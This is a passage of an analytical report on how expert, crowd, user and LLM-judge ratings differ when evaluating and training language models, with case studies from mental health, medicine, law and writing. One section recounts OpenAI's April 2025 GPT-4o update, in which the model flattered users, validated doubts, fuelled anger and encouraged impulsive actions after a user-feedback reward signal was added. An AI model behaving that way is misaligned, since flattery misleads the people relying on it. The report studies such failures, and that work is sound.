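The all-expert plan is the worst use of the money, because it spends nine-tenths of it on questions outside the experts' subject. The other two plans are almost equally accurate overall, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see little reason to hire experts. But the all-crowd plan gets half of the specialist pairs wrong.

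Cheaper crowd labels wouldn't solve this. At $0.10 each, the developer could buy 25 labels per pair and still get only half of the specialist pairs right. If the crowdworkers shared a misconception, their majority vote would be wrong even more often.

The mixed plan also needs a good router. If the router identified only 700 of the 1,000 specialist pairs and sent 300 general ones to experts by mistake, accuracy on specialist pairs would fall from 90% to 78%. The cost of each expert judgement matters even more. If each took an hour, as it did for GDPval's graders, it would cost $120 at the same hourly rate, and $25,000 would buy only 208 expert labels. The developer would then have to save experts for the pairs where a mistake could do the most harm, or pay them to write rubrics that apply to many answers.

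## When qualified experts disagree

Sending a question to an expert works best when most experts would answer it similarly. In the examples so far, each question had a right answer and experts usually found it. In mental health, however, experts often rate the same chatbot answer differently, and there is no reference book to check which rating is right.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently psychiatrists rate language models' answers to messages about mental health. They wrote 90 messages from invented users with problems such as depression, psychosis and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), varying how severe the symptoms were and how directly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90, which gave 360 answers.

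Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales, practising on examples and discussing their differences. Each then rated every answer alone, without knowing which model had written it. They used eight scales from 1 to 5. The best score was always 5, so a 5 for severity of harm meant no foreseeable harm.

| Factor | Psychiatrist A's average | Psychiatrist B's average | Psychiatrist C's average | Single-rater intraclass correlation |
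|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

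Researchers commonly call an intraclass correlation below 0.40 poor, and all eight correlations were below 0.30. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise the correlations to between 0.22 and 0.56. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which means agreement was lower than expected by chance.

The team also measured how far, on average, the three scores for an answer lay from their mean. This distance was 0.598 points for answers about suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. For comparison, it is 0.67 for scores of 5, 4 and 3, and 0.44 for scores of 5, 5 and 4. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022), but it is small. According to the paper's abstract, suicide and self-harm caused more disagreement than any other category, but the distance for hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602.

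### Three clinical outlooks

After the ratings, the team interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and concluded that they had three different outlooks. Psychiatrist A put safety first and generally passed answers that did no active harm, even if they offered little therapeutic help. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make the user close the chat and not try again.

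Psychiatrist C emphasised cultural context and had the strictest standards. A chatbot can't know how isolated its users are or whom they can turn to, so C wanted it to tell them explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and C gave 332 of the 360 (92%) a 2 for boundaries. Expert A thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

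An average of these scores may match neither psychiatrist's view. Suppose an answer recommends a therapist but never mentions that it comes from an AI. A gives it a 4 and C gives it a 2, so the average is 3. In the rubric, a 3 describes an answer that has a partial disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor", but is still a little too directive, which is not how either psychiatrist judged this one.

Averaging can also select an answer that nobody likes best. A developer might have three replies to a user with suicidal thoughts: a brief referral to a crisis line, a long, warm conversation, and a mixture of the two. A psychiatrist who puts safety first might score them 5, 2 and 4, and one who puts engagement first might score them 2, 5 and 4. The mixture has the highest average, 4, against 3.5 for each of the others. Both psychiatrists consider it good, although Jafari and colleagues regard such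 compromises as a failure. An average is more dangerous when it hides a serious objection. An answer that one psychiatrist considers inadequate, with scores of 5, 5 and 2, has the same average as an answer that all three score 4.

### Whether the disagreement is principled

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle and that better measurement would not resolve the disagreement. The evidence for this is strong on boundaries, where psychiatrist C's scores follow a rule that C could state, but much weaker on the other factors.

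The harm ratings fit the explanation badly. On the printed scale, high scores mean little harm, but Jafari and colleagues interpret C's high scores as a sign that C saw the most harm, in keeping with C's strictness elsewhere. If C used the scale as printed, C saw the least harm of the three psychiatrists, and B, who put engagement first, saw more harm than A, who put safety first. If C reversed the scale, C thought a typical answer was close to lethal, which is hard to believe, and some of the disagreement came from C's mistake.

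The interviews can't settle the matter, because the team held them after the ratings and used them to explain patterns in the scores. People can give a sensible reason for a score based on a general impression. The psychiatrists seem to have relied on such impressions, since their scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914.

Jafari and colleagues had only one psychiatrist per outlook, so they also couldn't separate an outlook from a personal habit such as strict marking. A larger study could ask 30 psychiatrists to state their outlook before they rate anything. If outlooks explain the disagreement, psychiatrists who share one should agree with each other more than with the rest. The psychiatrists would also need to rate some answers twice, as SciArena's researchers did, because Jafari and colleagues couldn't tell how often a psychiatrist would change their own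 score.

Some evidence suggests that the split extends beyond these three people. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, whose ratings of safety, empathy and correctness also divided almost evenly. The account gives no figures for the split, and the poll took place at a presentation of the study's findings. The poll suggests that disagreement is common but doesn't show what causes it.

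The wording of the boundaries scale probably added to the disagreement. A score of 2 means an answer has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A score of 4 means it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. An answer that has no disclaimer but sensibly recommends a therapist fits half of each description. If A and C had rated disclaimers and referrals separately, they would probably have agreed about what such an answer contained.

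Alpha can be negative even when psychiatrists don't rank the answers in opposite orders. If A had given every answer a 4 and C had given every answer a 2, alpha would be about −1, although neither would have rated any answer above another. The intraclass correlation falls when the answers are similar in quality. If raters and noise contribute a variance of 1.0, the correlation is 0.67 when the variance between answers is 2.0, but only 0.17 when it is 0.2. The average harm scores, between 3.9 and 4.8, suggest that most of the answers were fairly safe, which would leave little variation for the psychiatrists to agree about.

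Missing information may explain more of the disagreement. Psychiatrists normally see a patient's face, know the patient's history and ask questions, but here they had only one message and one reply. B pointed out that each rater has to imagine the user and may imagine a different person. Two psychiatrists with the same principles could then give different scores. The team could test this by adding the user's age, history and family support to each message.

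### Panels that agreed more

Other mental health professionals have agreed much more closely. For *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 licensed or professionally trained practitioners through Upwork and checked each person's credentials. The study used 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where therapists answer questions about subjects such as anxiety, parenting and grief. Five practitioners rated four answers to each question side by side, one from a human therapist and the others from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Alpha ranged from 0.72 for toxicity to 0.83 for empathy.

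Agreement was easier in CounselBench because raters could compare the answers directly and the answers differed widely in quality, with average overall scores of 4.29 for Llama and 2.60 for the human therapists. Many of the questions were also less urgent than a message about suicide. Li and colleagues calculated alpha for each question and averaged the results, so each value came from only four answers. They didn't report alpha for the yes-or-no rating of whether an answer gave medical advice that should come only from a licensed professional, which is one of the most important ratings for safety.

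In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, a safety test developed at the mental health company Spring Health. Six of the company's clinicians, with 8 to 21 years' experience, judged 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. Three clinicians rated each conversation, using a form whose 30 specific items produced ratings on five dimensions. Alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.77, and all three clinicians gave the same rating 75% of the time.

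The VERA-MH rubric, which has boundaries as one of its five dimensions, includes a rule on the question that divided A and C, whether a chatbot should disclose that it is an AI. If the chatbot fails to disclose this, the rating is "suboptimal" with low potential for harm. A clinician who thinks disclosure is essential and one who thinks it is unnecessary would therefore give the same rating. High agreement shows that clinicians can apply a rule consistently, though they might not all have written the same one. Even so, in roughly 30 of the 450 sets of ratings, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm".

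In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026) consulted psychologists and psychiatrists and wrote seven yes-or-no criteria for answers to users with delusions or hallucinations. Two people without clinical training applied the criteria to 64 answers, and their ratings agreed with a kappa of 0.80. This is evidence that the criteria are clear, but not that experts agree.

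One of these criteria treats challenging or questioning a delusion as a fault. But OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes work with more than 170 clinicians, gives an example of a good answer that challenges a delusion by telling a frightened user that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. Both teams consulted clinicians, and raters could apply either standard consistently, so agreement among raters wouldn't show which standard is better for patients. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. If half the answers were desirable, that corresponds to a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54.

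Agreement varies elsewhere in medicine. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians agreed 67% of the time on one set of diagnostic cases and 95% on another about managing patients. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), one oncologist matched the study's labels on all 50 cancer cases, while another matched 34. The second oncologist identified 19 of 20 "unsupported" cases but only one of ten with "insufficient information". The paper suggests that one may have applied the written definitions strictly while the other followed preferred clinical practice.

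### What a weight does without a shared standard

Log-odds weights depend on how often each expert is right, but when experts disagree about what a good answer is, a larger weight favours one expert's standard over another's. In the example with three replies to a suicidal user, equal weights select the mixture. The brief referral wins if the psychiatrist who puts safety first has more than two-thirds of the weight, and the warm conversation wins if the one who puts engagement first does. The weights therefore decide how the chatbot treats the user, though the developer may describe them as a measure of trust.

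Weights can similarly change the result of a test with a pass mark. With equal weights, the three psychiatrists' average score for boundaries is 3.16. Tripling A's weight raises it to 3.43, and tripling C's lowers it to 2.75. If the pass mark were 3, a typical answer would pass if the developer tripled A's weight and fail if it tripled C's.

Weighting raters by estimated accuracy would favour one outlook without making this visible to the developer. If a score of 3 or more counts as a pass, A passed every answer and C failed 92% of them. If B also passed every answer, C would match the majority on at most 28 of 360, which gives a log-odds weight of −2.5. With a negative weight, C's ratings would count as evidence for the opposite verdict, only because C applied a rule consistently. Gold questions wouldn't help, because whoever wrote the answers would first have to decide whether a missing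 disclaimer is a fault.

Increasing C's weight might still have little effect on training. If a developer turned the scores into preference pairs, about 85% of randomly chosen pairs would be ties for C, who gave both answers a 2. OpenAI dropped ties when it trained InstructGPT. To train a model on C's standard, the developer would need to include more answers that remind users they are talking to an AI.

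### Discussion and adjudication

The usual response to disagreement is to discuss it and, if that fails, to let a senior expert decide. This is called adjudication. A careful version has four steps:

1. The experts rate every answer alone.
2. They compare scores and correct any misreadings of the answers or the rubric.
3. They rate the disputed answers again in private.
4. A senior expert reads the reasons for any remaining disagreement and makes the final decision.

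In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist settled disagreements about patients' records and classified each disagreement as a difference only in wording, an error that wouldn't affect care, or one that would have changed treatment. A panel that tracks these categories can see how often its adjudicator corrects mistakes and how often the adjudicator chooses between defensible views.

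Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their panel, because the psychiatrists had already attended a calibration session and either Psychiatrist A or C would have had to give up a clinical principle. Psychiatrist B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." The objection to adjudication is reasonable on boundaries, but discussion could still have exposed a reversed harm scale or an ambiguous rubric.

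Discussion can also lead people to agree with whoever argues most confidently. *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026) found a similar problem when language models discussed their disagreements about which type of delusion a diary contained. They scored 0.545 out of 1 after discussion, compared with 0.618 when a single model decided. In one example, a model gave up its position by the second turn. People may behave differently, but having them rate again in private reduces the pressure to conform.

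Adjudication takes a lot of a senior expert's time. A and C gave different scores on roughly 1,900 items, about two-thirds of the total, and reviewing those at one minute each would take 32 hours. Only the adjudicator's rating counts on disputed items, so the method works best when that person rarely overrules a majority. In the VERA-MH study, the psychologist was the lone dissenter in only 7 of 113 two-to-one splits, so letting the psychologist decide would have changed few ratings.

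### Keeping the distribution of ratings

A developer can instead keep every score and train a model to predict what share of psychiatrists would give a new answer each score from 1 to 5. The developer can then reject, for example, any answer that the model predicts more than 20% of psychiatrists would score 2 or lower. This rule would distinguish scores of 5, 5 and 2 from three 4s, although both sets average 4.

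Even when the training data includes every expert's vote, a Bradley-Terry reward model can give the same scores whether experts disagree or all share a weak preference. Suppose two psychiatrists prefer the first answer in a pair and one prefers the second. The model would fit these votes best by scoring the first answer ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the second. The gap would be the same if every psychiatrist slightly preferred the first answer and had a two-thirds chance of choosing it. Reinforcement learning would favour the first answer in either case, and the minority's objection would have no separate effect.

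The main drawback of using a distribution is that it requires many ratings. If 30% of psychiatrists object to an answer, a developer would need ratings from about 80 psychiatrists to estimate that share to within ten percentage points. Jury learning reduces the number of ratings needed by predicting how each person would rate answers they haven't seen, but it still needs many raters and accurate predictions. A distribution also includes both careless scores and principled objections, so the developer needs repeat ratings to tell them apart.

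Jafari and colleagues suggest treating strong disagreement as a signal to involve a person or make the chatbot behave more conservatively. Human review would be very expensive for a popular chatbot. Bentley and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal plans or intent in conversations with ChatGPT, and spending five minutes on each person would take 100,000 hours a week. Making the chatbot more conservative is cheaper, but it favours the safety-first outlook on questions where psychiatrists disagree. Jafari and colleagues also warn that ending supportive conversations too readily may harm people who have little access to professional care.

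### A reward model for each outlook

Another option is to ask experts to state their outlook before they rate, and then train a separate reward model on each group's ratings. If $r_g$ is the reward model for outlook $g$, the developer can combine the scores as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_g \lambda_g(x)\, r_g(x,y),$$

where $\lambda_g(x)$ is the weight of that outlook in situation $x$, and the weights add up to 1. A crisis line could give most of the weight to safety, while a service that helps people practise social skills could give more to engagement. The developer can then see and defend the choice, which is harder when one reward model has absorbed a mixture of outlooks.

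A general chatbot often can't tell which outlook to apply. A user who asks about coping with stress, for example, may be curious or in crisis. Jafari and colleagues describe choosing outlooks during a conversation as an unsolved problem. One alternative is to score each answer under every outlook and pick the one with the highest minimum score, so that no group finds it unacceptable. But the strictest group then has the most influence, so on boundaries this rule would mostly follow Psychiatrist C.

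Training three reward models also takes roughly three times as many ratings as training one, and each outlook needs several experts so that its model doesn't just imitate one person. The developer must put the models' scores on a common scale, because a model whose scores vary twice as much as another's will have more influence than its weight suggests.

There is little direct evidence that this approach works. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), clinicians preferred the answers of a therapy model trained on several objectives to those of the original model on every dimension. That is encouraging for training with separate objectives, but it doesn't show that separate reward models for clinicians' outlooks would beat one trained on all the ratings.

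### Separating facts from values

A developer can also split a broad rating into smaller questions before experts see it. For a rating of boundaries, raters would first record whether the answer says it comes from an AI, recommends professional help or offers a diagnosis. Researchers would then study how reminders affect users, such as whether they make people rely less on the chatbot or leave before they get help. Finally, someone would decide whether the benefits justify requiring reminders. Coyne's distinction between evidence and authority suggests that clinicians' judgments should get extra weight in the second step, but not automatically in the third.

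Raters tend to agree on narrow questions about what an answer contains. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians had a kappa of 0.936 when they judged whether a model had given in to a patient's demands. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) coded answers for five features and found agreement that ranged from 0.64 for recognising the danger directly to 0.82 for naming a specific source of help.

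Experts can disagree about values even when a question is broken into simpler parts. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians labelled whether each choice in 50 clinical cases promoted, violated or didn't affect particular values. They agreed only 59% of the time, with an alpha of 0.527, even though they didn't have to say which value mattered more.

Splitting the rating into separate items takes more time per answer (VERA-MH's form has 30), and a checklist can miss what makes a reply feel cold or patronising. The developer must also combine the item scores. A developer who deducts one point for a missing disclaimer and three for a missing referral is judging how much each matters, as HealthBench's developers did when they set its points. Patients and their families may have as much reason as psychiatrists to want a say in those judgements.

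## How expert ratings compare with crowd, user and model ratings

Experts who disagree with one another may still know things that crowdworkers don't, in which case giving them more weight would change what a model learns. To measure the difference, researchers need both groups to rate the same answers. In MultiPref, the dataset on which Huang and colleagues tested their reliability weights, two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each pair of answers, which came from six language models. Jha (2026), an independent researcher, used these labels in the preprint *Whose Gold?* to test how much the choice of raters matters.

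### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

In MultiPref, raters label answer A as better, answer B as better, or the two as tied. The two experts who judged each item (one prompt with its two answers) disagreed 50.1% of the time, which contradicts MultiPref's initial assumption that raters within a group would not vary.

When two experts disagree, neither label has a majority, so Jha needed a rule for assigning the final label. Depending on the rule, the share of items on which experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 items, 28% of the total, where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these items. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% only one group called a tie.

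Jha found similar figures for MT-Bench, where the test's own authors and recruited experts, neither of them an ordinary crowd, had judged the same answers. On 246 comparisons where neither group disagreed internally, the two groups differed on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

These numbers seem to show that experts and crowdworkers judge differently, but chance could produce most of the gap. Suppose all raters belong to one pool, and each has a two-thirds chance of giving an item the label that the pool favours. Otherwise, they choose either of the other two labels equally often. Two such raters would agree half the time, as MultiPref's experts did. When they agreed, they would have the favoured label 8/9 of the time and each of the others 1/18 of the time. If two more raters from the same pool also agreed with each other, the chance that the two teams gave different labels would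 be

$$1-\left[\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^2+2\left(\tfrac{1}{18}\right)^2\right]\approx 0.20.$$

They would pick opposite winners on up to 10% of items. Both figures are close to Jha's, even though this example involves no experts. A fair comparison would also measure how often two teams of crowdworkers disagree. That requires at least four crowdworkers per item, and MultiPref has two.

### Why the ranking stayed the same

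Jha ranked the six models using the crowd's labels and again using the experts', and the order was identical. A ranking can stay the same when many labels change because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose crowdworkers prefer one model's answers in 550 of 1,000 comparisons, and experts reverse 92 of the 1,000 verdicts. If 46 reversals go each way, the model still has 550 wins. If 60 go against it and 32 in its favour, it has 522 and is still ahead.

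In MultiPref, switching from expert to crowd labels changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models swap places only if the difference between their changes is larger than the gap between them. Jha estimated that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If it follows a normal distribution, the chance that two models $g$ points apart will swap is

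$$P(\text{swap}) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{2.6}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The closest two models in the ranking were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. The largest gap was 11.1 points, too wide for any realistic change to close.

A longer ranking has more neighbours and usually smaller gaps. Jha imagined ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, which would put them 2.2 points apart. Each of the nine neighbouring pairs would have about a 20% chance of swapping, so the chance of at least one swap would be

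$$1-0.801^9\approx 0.86.$$

With 20 models, it would be 0.9997.

The estimate of 0.86 is rough. Jha supports it by showing that the formula gives 28% for six evenly spaced models, which matches the result he got by repeatedly resampling MultiPref's items and recalculating both rankings. But the six real models were unevenly spaced, and with their actual gaps the formula gives about 60%, so it may exaggerate how often a change of raters alters a ranking. Public leaderboards, however, often contain dozens of closely matched models, which makes swaps more likely. A swap between two models a point apart matters little to most people choosing between them.

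Differences between raters affect training on individual items more than they affect overall win rates. A reward model averages over similar items, so scattered errors partly cancel there too, but errors that all concern one subject don't. Suppose 50 of 10,000 items are about drug interactions, and crowdworkers prefer the dangerous answer on 40 of them. Correcting all 40 would change the overall win rate of a model that appeared in every comparison by at most 0.4 percentage points. But a reward model trained on the uncorrected labels would mostly learn to favor dangerous answers about drug interactions.

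Jha conjectures that differences between raters carry over into reward models and into routing, but he tested neither.

### Hate speech

An expert can add little when crowdworkers have clear instructions and already agree. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, had six crowdworkers judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. One subject expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's labels. Members of the public wrote the comments, so the results apply only indirectly to ratings of model answers.

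The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of comments (kappa 0.73). Agreement was 96.3% on the 81 comments where the crowdworkers had been unanimous and 71.8% on the 39 where they had split. If the expert had reviewed only those 39, the team would still have found 11 of the 14 disagreements.

The wording of the task probably helped. Crowdworkers answered two narrow questions about whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. In an earlier trial, a different group answered one broad question about whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and their kappa was only 0.175. Splitting the question may have helped crowdworkers distinguish criticising a policy from attacking a group, which an expert would have done without help. The team used only one expert, so it couldn't tell whether another would have agreed as closely.

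### Trained writers and general readers

Trained and untrained readers have reached opposite verdicts on writing, which is harder to break into narrow questions. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked AI models and writers who had, or were studying for, a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Without knowing who had written the passages, 516 college-educated readers and 28 MFA-trained readers chose which passage in each pair was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

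The models first worked from instructions and examples alone. The team then trained GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors and repeated the comparison. The percentages below are how often each group chose the AI passage:

| Question and type of AI passage | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the author's style, instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Better written, instructions only | 27% | 57% |
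| Closer to the author's style, trained on the author | 74% | 80% |
| Better written, trained on the author | 58% | 70% |

The paper reports odds ratios, which make the differences look larger. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. For writing quality with instructions only, the ratios are 0.13 for MFA-trained readers and 1.82 for general readers. The first two rows of the table undo the squaring.

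In the second row, the winner depends on how the readers are weighted. If every reader made the same number of comparisons and counted equally, the 516 general readers would outvote the 28 trained ones, and the AI passages would win. For the human passages to win, each trained reader would need about six times the weight of a general reader. In the last two rows, the AI passages win under any positive weights because both groups preferred them.

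The trained readers also agreed with one another much more than general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08 for writing quality with instructions only. This suggests that they shared a standard, though it may not be the right one for every purpose. A company making a tool for novelists might want their judgement, while one making light entertainment might reasonably prefer that of general readers.

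The trained readers' preferences may also reflect more than literary skill. These readers were much less likely to choose passages that software identified as machine-written, and clichés explained only about a sixth of this effect. Some may have recognised a chatbot's style and disliked it for that reason. The readers also came from the group of writers who produced the human passages, although nobody judged their own work.

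### Doctors, lawyers and laypeople

Experts have a clearer advantage on factual subjects, because a fluent answer can be wrong in ways a layperson can't see. In an early study, *Credible without Credit*, Peskoff and Stewart (2023) had ten experts assess two models' answers to 100 questions in science and culture. The experts found the answers consistently coherent and concise, but mixed in accuracy.

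Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, collected 30 health questions from an online forum and had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer each one. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated GPT-5 highest on accuracy, completeness and urgency. The laypeople rated all three models favourably and saw little difference between them.

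However, the physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated how trustworthy, practical and easy to understand the answers were. Three models can be equally easy to understand without being equally accurate. For ChatGPT, answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to follow. Training only on the physicians' scores might therefore produce answers that are correct but less useful to patients.

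*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, a study of inflammatory bowel disease, had patients and physicians rate doctors' and ChatGPT's answers on the same qualities. Physicians judged the doctors' answers more accurate, while patients rated ChatGPT's slightly higher on accuracy. Neither group saw a difference in overall quality, so a single overall score would have hidden this disagreement. Patients also found more emotional depth in the doctors' answers, while physicians saw no difference in empathy. The case for giving physicians' ratings extra weight is stronger for accuracy than for whether a patient feels understood.

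In law, laypeople's ratings could also discourage proper caution. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports that when people didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from lawyers. The model's language was more complex, so simpler wording doesn't explain its advantage. Lawyers often present both sides of an argument and warn against certainty, which may make people less willing to act. If a developer rewarded a model for giving advice that people are willing to act on, the model could learn to leave out those warnings even when a client needs them.

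### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to weigh favourable user reactions to an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, against doubts among its own testers. The update made the model too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

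OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It said user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

A small numerical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a reckless business plan. The main reward model gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a model trained on users' reactions gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If user reactions have a weight of $\alpha$ and the main signal has the rest, the flattering reply wins when

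$$0.6\,\alpha > 0.2\,(1-\alpha), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha > 0.25.$$

User reactions can therefore change the model's behaviour while they still have much less weight than the main signal.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the testers OpenAI calls experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, rather than specialists in subjects such as medicine. They hadn't explicitly identified flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery then.

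OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It completed the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it three days later. The company called the launch "the wrong call" and said that the testers had been noticing a problem its other measures missed. It promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when numerical results look good.

This is a clear case of a few experienced testers noticing something that a larger group of users had missed or even liked. It is weaker evidence that such testers are usually right, because OpenAI doesn't say how often they had objected to earlier updates that turned out well. If testers find something slightly wrong with most new models, blocking every model they object to would block many good ones. Their vague warning would have been more useful as a reason to investigate, for example by asking them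 for transcripts and testing whether the model agreed with obviously bad ideas.

The episode also shows a limitation of rater weights. Giving these testers' ratings ten times the weight in training would not have helped if OpenAI still let user reactions decide whether to launch.

### LLM judges in place of experts

Several studies find that LLM judges' ratings are closer to laypeople's than to experts'. Jha tested three open models as judges on MultiPref, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. On items where a judge's verdict didn't depend on the order of the answers, all three agreed more often with crowdworkers than with experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. When Jha included the other items, the differences fell to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three were no longer statistically clear.

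Jha suggests that developers may have trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences, but he couldn't test this without records of their training data. The way he asked the question mattered more than the choice of raters. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the judges' preferences on 24% to 45% of items. When he changed only the format of one judge's verdict, the judge gave the same verdict on just 47% of items. A developer should therefore check that a judge's verdicts are consistent before measuring how well they agree with experts'.

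Legal judgements show a similar pattern. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) compared models with ordinary people and legal professionals on questions about contracts with hidden fees, and most models answered more like the ordinary people. This is useful to a court that wants to know how the public understands a contract, but it is a disadvantage if the model is meant to replace a lawyer as a rater.

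*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared a GPT-4 judge with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. In each field, the experts and the judge read two models' answers to 25 questions and chose the better answer to each. The judge agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time, while the dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 60% and 72%. If both answers were equally likely to win, the judge's kappas would be 0.28 with the dietitians and 0.20 with the psychologists, compared with 0.50 and 0.44 among the experts.

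The explanations help account for the gap. The judge tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, whereas experts often preferred a short answer that wouldn't overwhelm a client. The judge also missed harmful advice. One psychologist objected strongly to an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its overall agreement with experts by four percentage points in each field, or one question out of 25, but in mental health it cut agreement on clarity from 70% to 40%.

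Judges newer than GPT-4 can also miss errors that experts notice. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged open-ended answers by comparing them with a reference answer. Its agreement with medical experts had a kappa of 0.649. The judge relied more on overlap in wording with the reference, and often missed errors that depended on context.

Model performance can also vary widely within a profession. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, tested six models on labelling tasks in finance, law and biomedicine, treating experts' labels as the correct answers. Among the four models without extended reasoning, the best result was 86.5% on one legal task and 47.5% on another. Asking these four to reason step by step lowered their average accuracy. The models date from early 2025 or before, so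 newer ones may score higher, but a good result on one legal task would still be poor evidence of how a model performs on another.

Model judges seem to do best when experts have already decided what to look for. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 matched physicians' labels slightly better than the average physician did, but it was applying criteria that physicians had agreed on. Szymanski and colleagues' judge assessed advice without criteria agreed by experts. This favours using scarce expert time to write criteria and check samples of a judge's ratings.

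### Whether expert labels train better models

More accurate labels don't necessarily produce a better model, because the same money could buy many more cheap ones. In the hate-speech study, for example, Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers on labels from crowdworkers, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5, then tested them against the crowd's majority verdicts on separate comments. They scored the classifiers by macro-F1, which averages performance on hostile and non-hostile comments and has a maximum of 1.

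One classifier scored 0.726 with 3,800 crowd labels, which cost $316. GPT-5.2 labelled a much larger set of comments for about $28, and the same classifier scored 0.771 with 24,774 of those labels. Two of the other three classifiers also scored higher with the larger set than with the crowd labels.

The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of the 120 comments but with Qwen on only 75.8%. Even so, 24,774 Qwen labels trained classifiers about as well as 3,800 labels from individual crowdworkers. The larger number of Qwen labels made up for their apparently lower accuracy. But classifiers trained on model labels were more confident when they were wrong, which makes their errors harder to find if people review only uncertain cases. The results cover one narrow task, and the team didn't train a classifier on the expert's labels.

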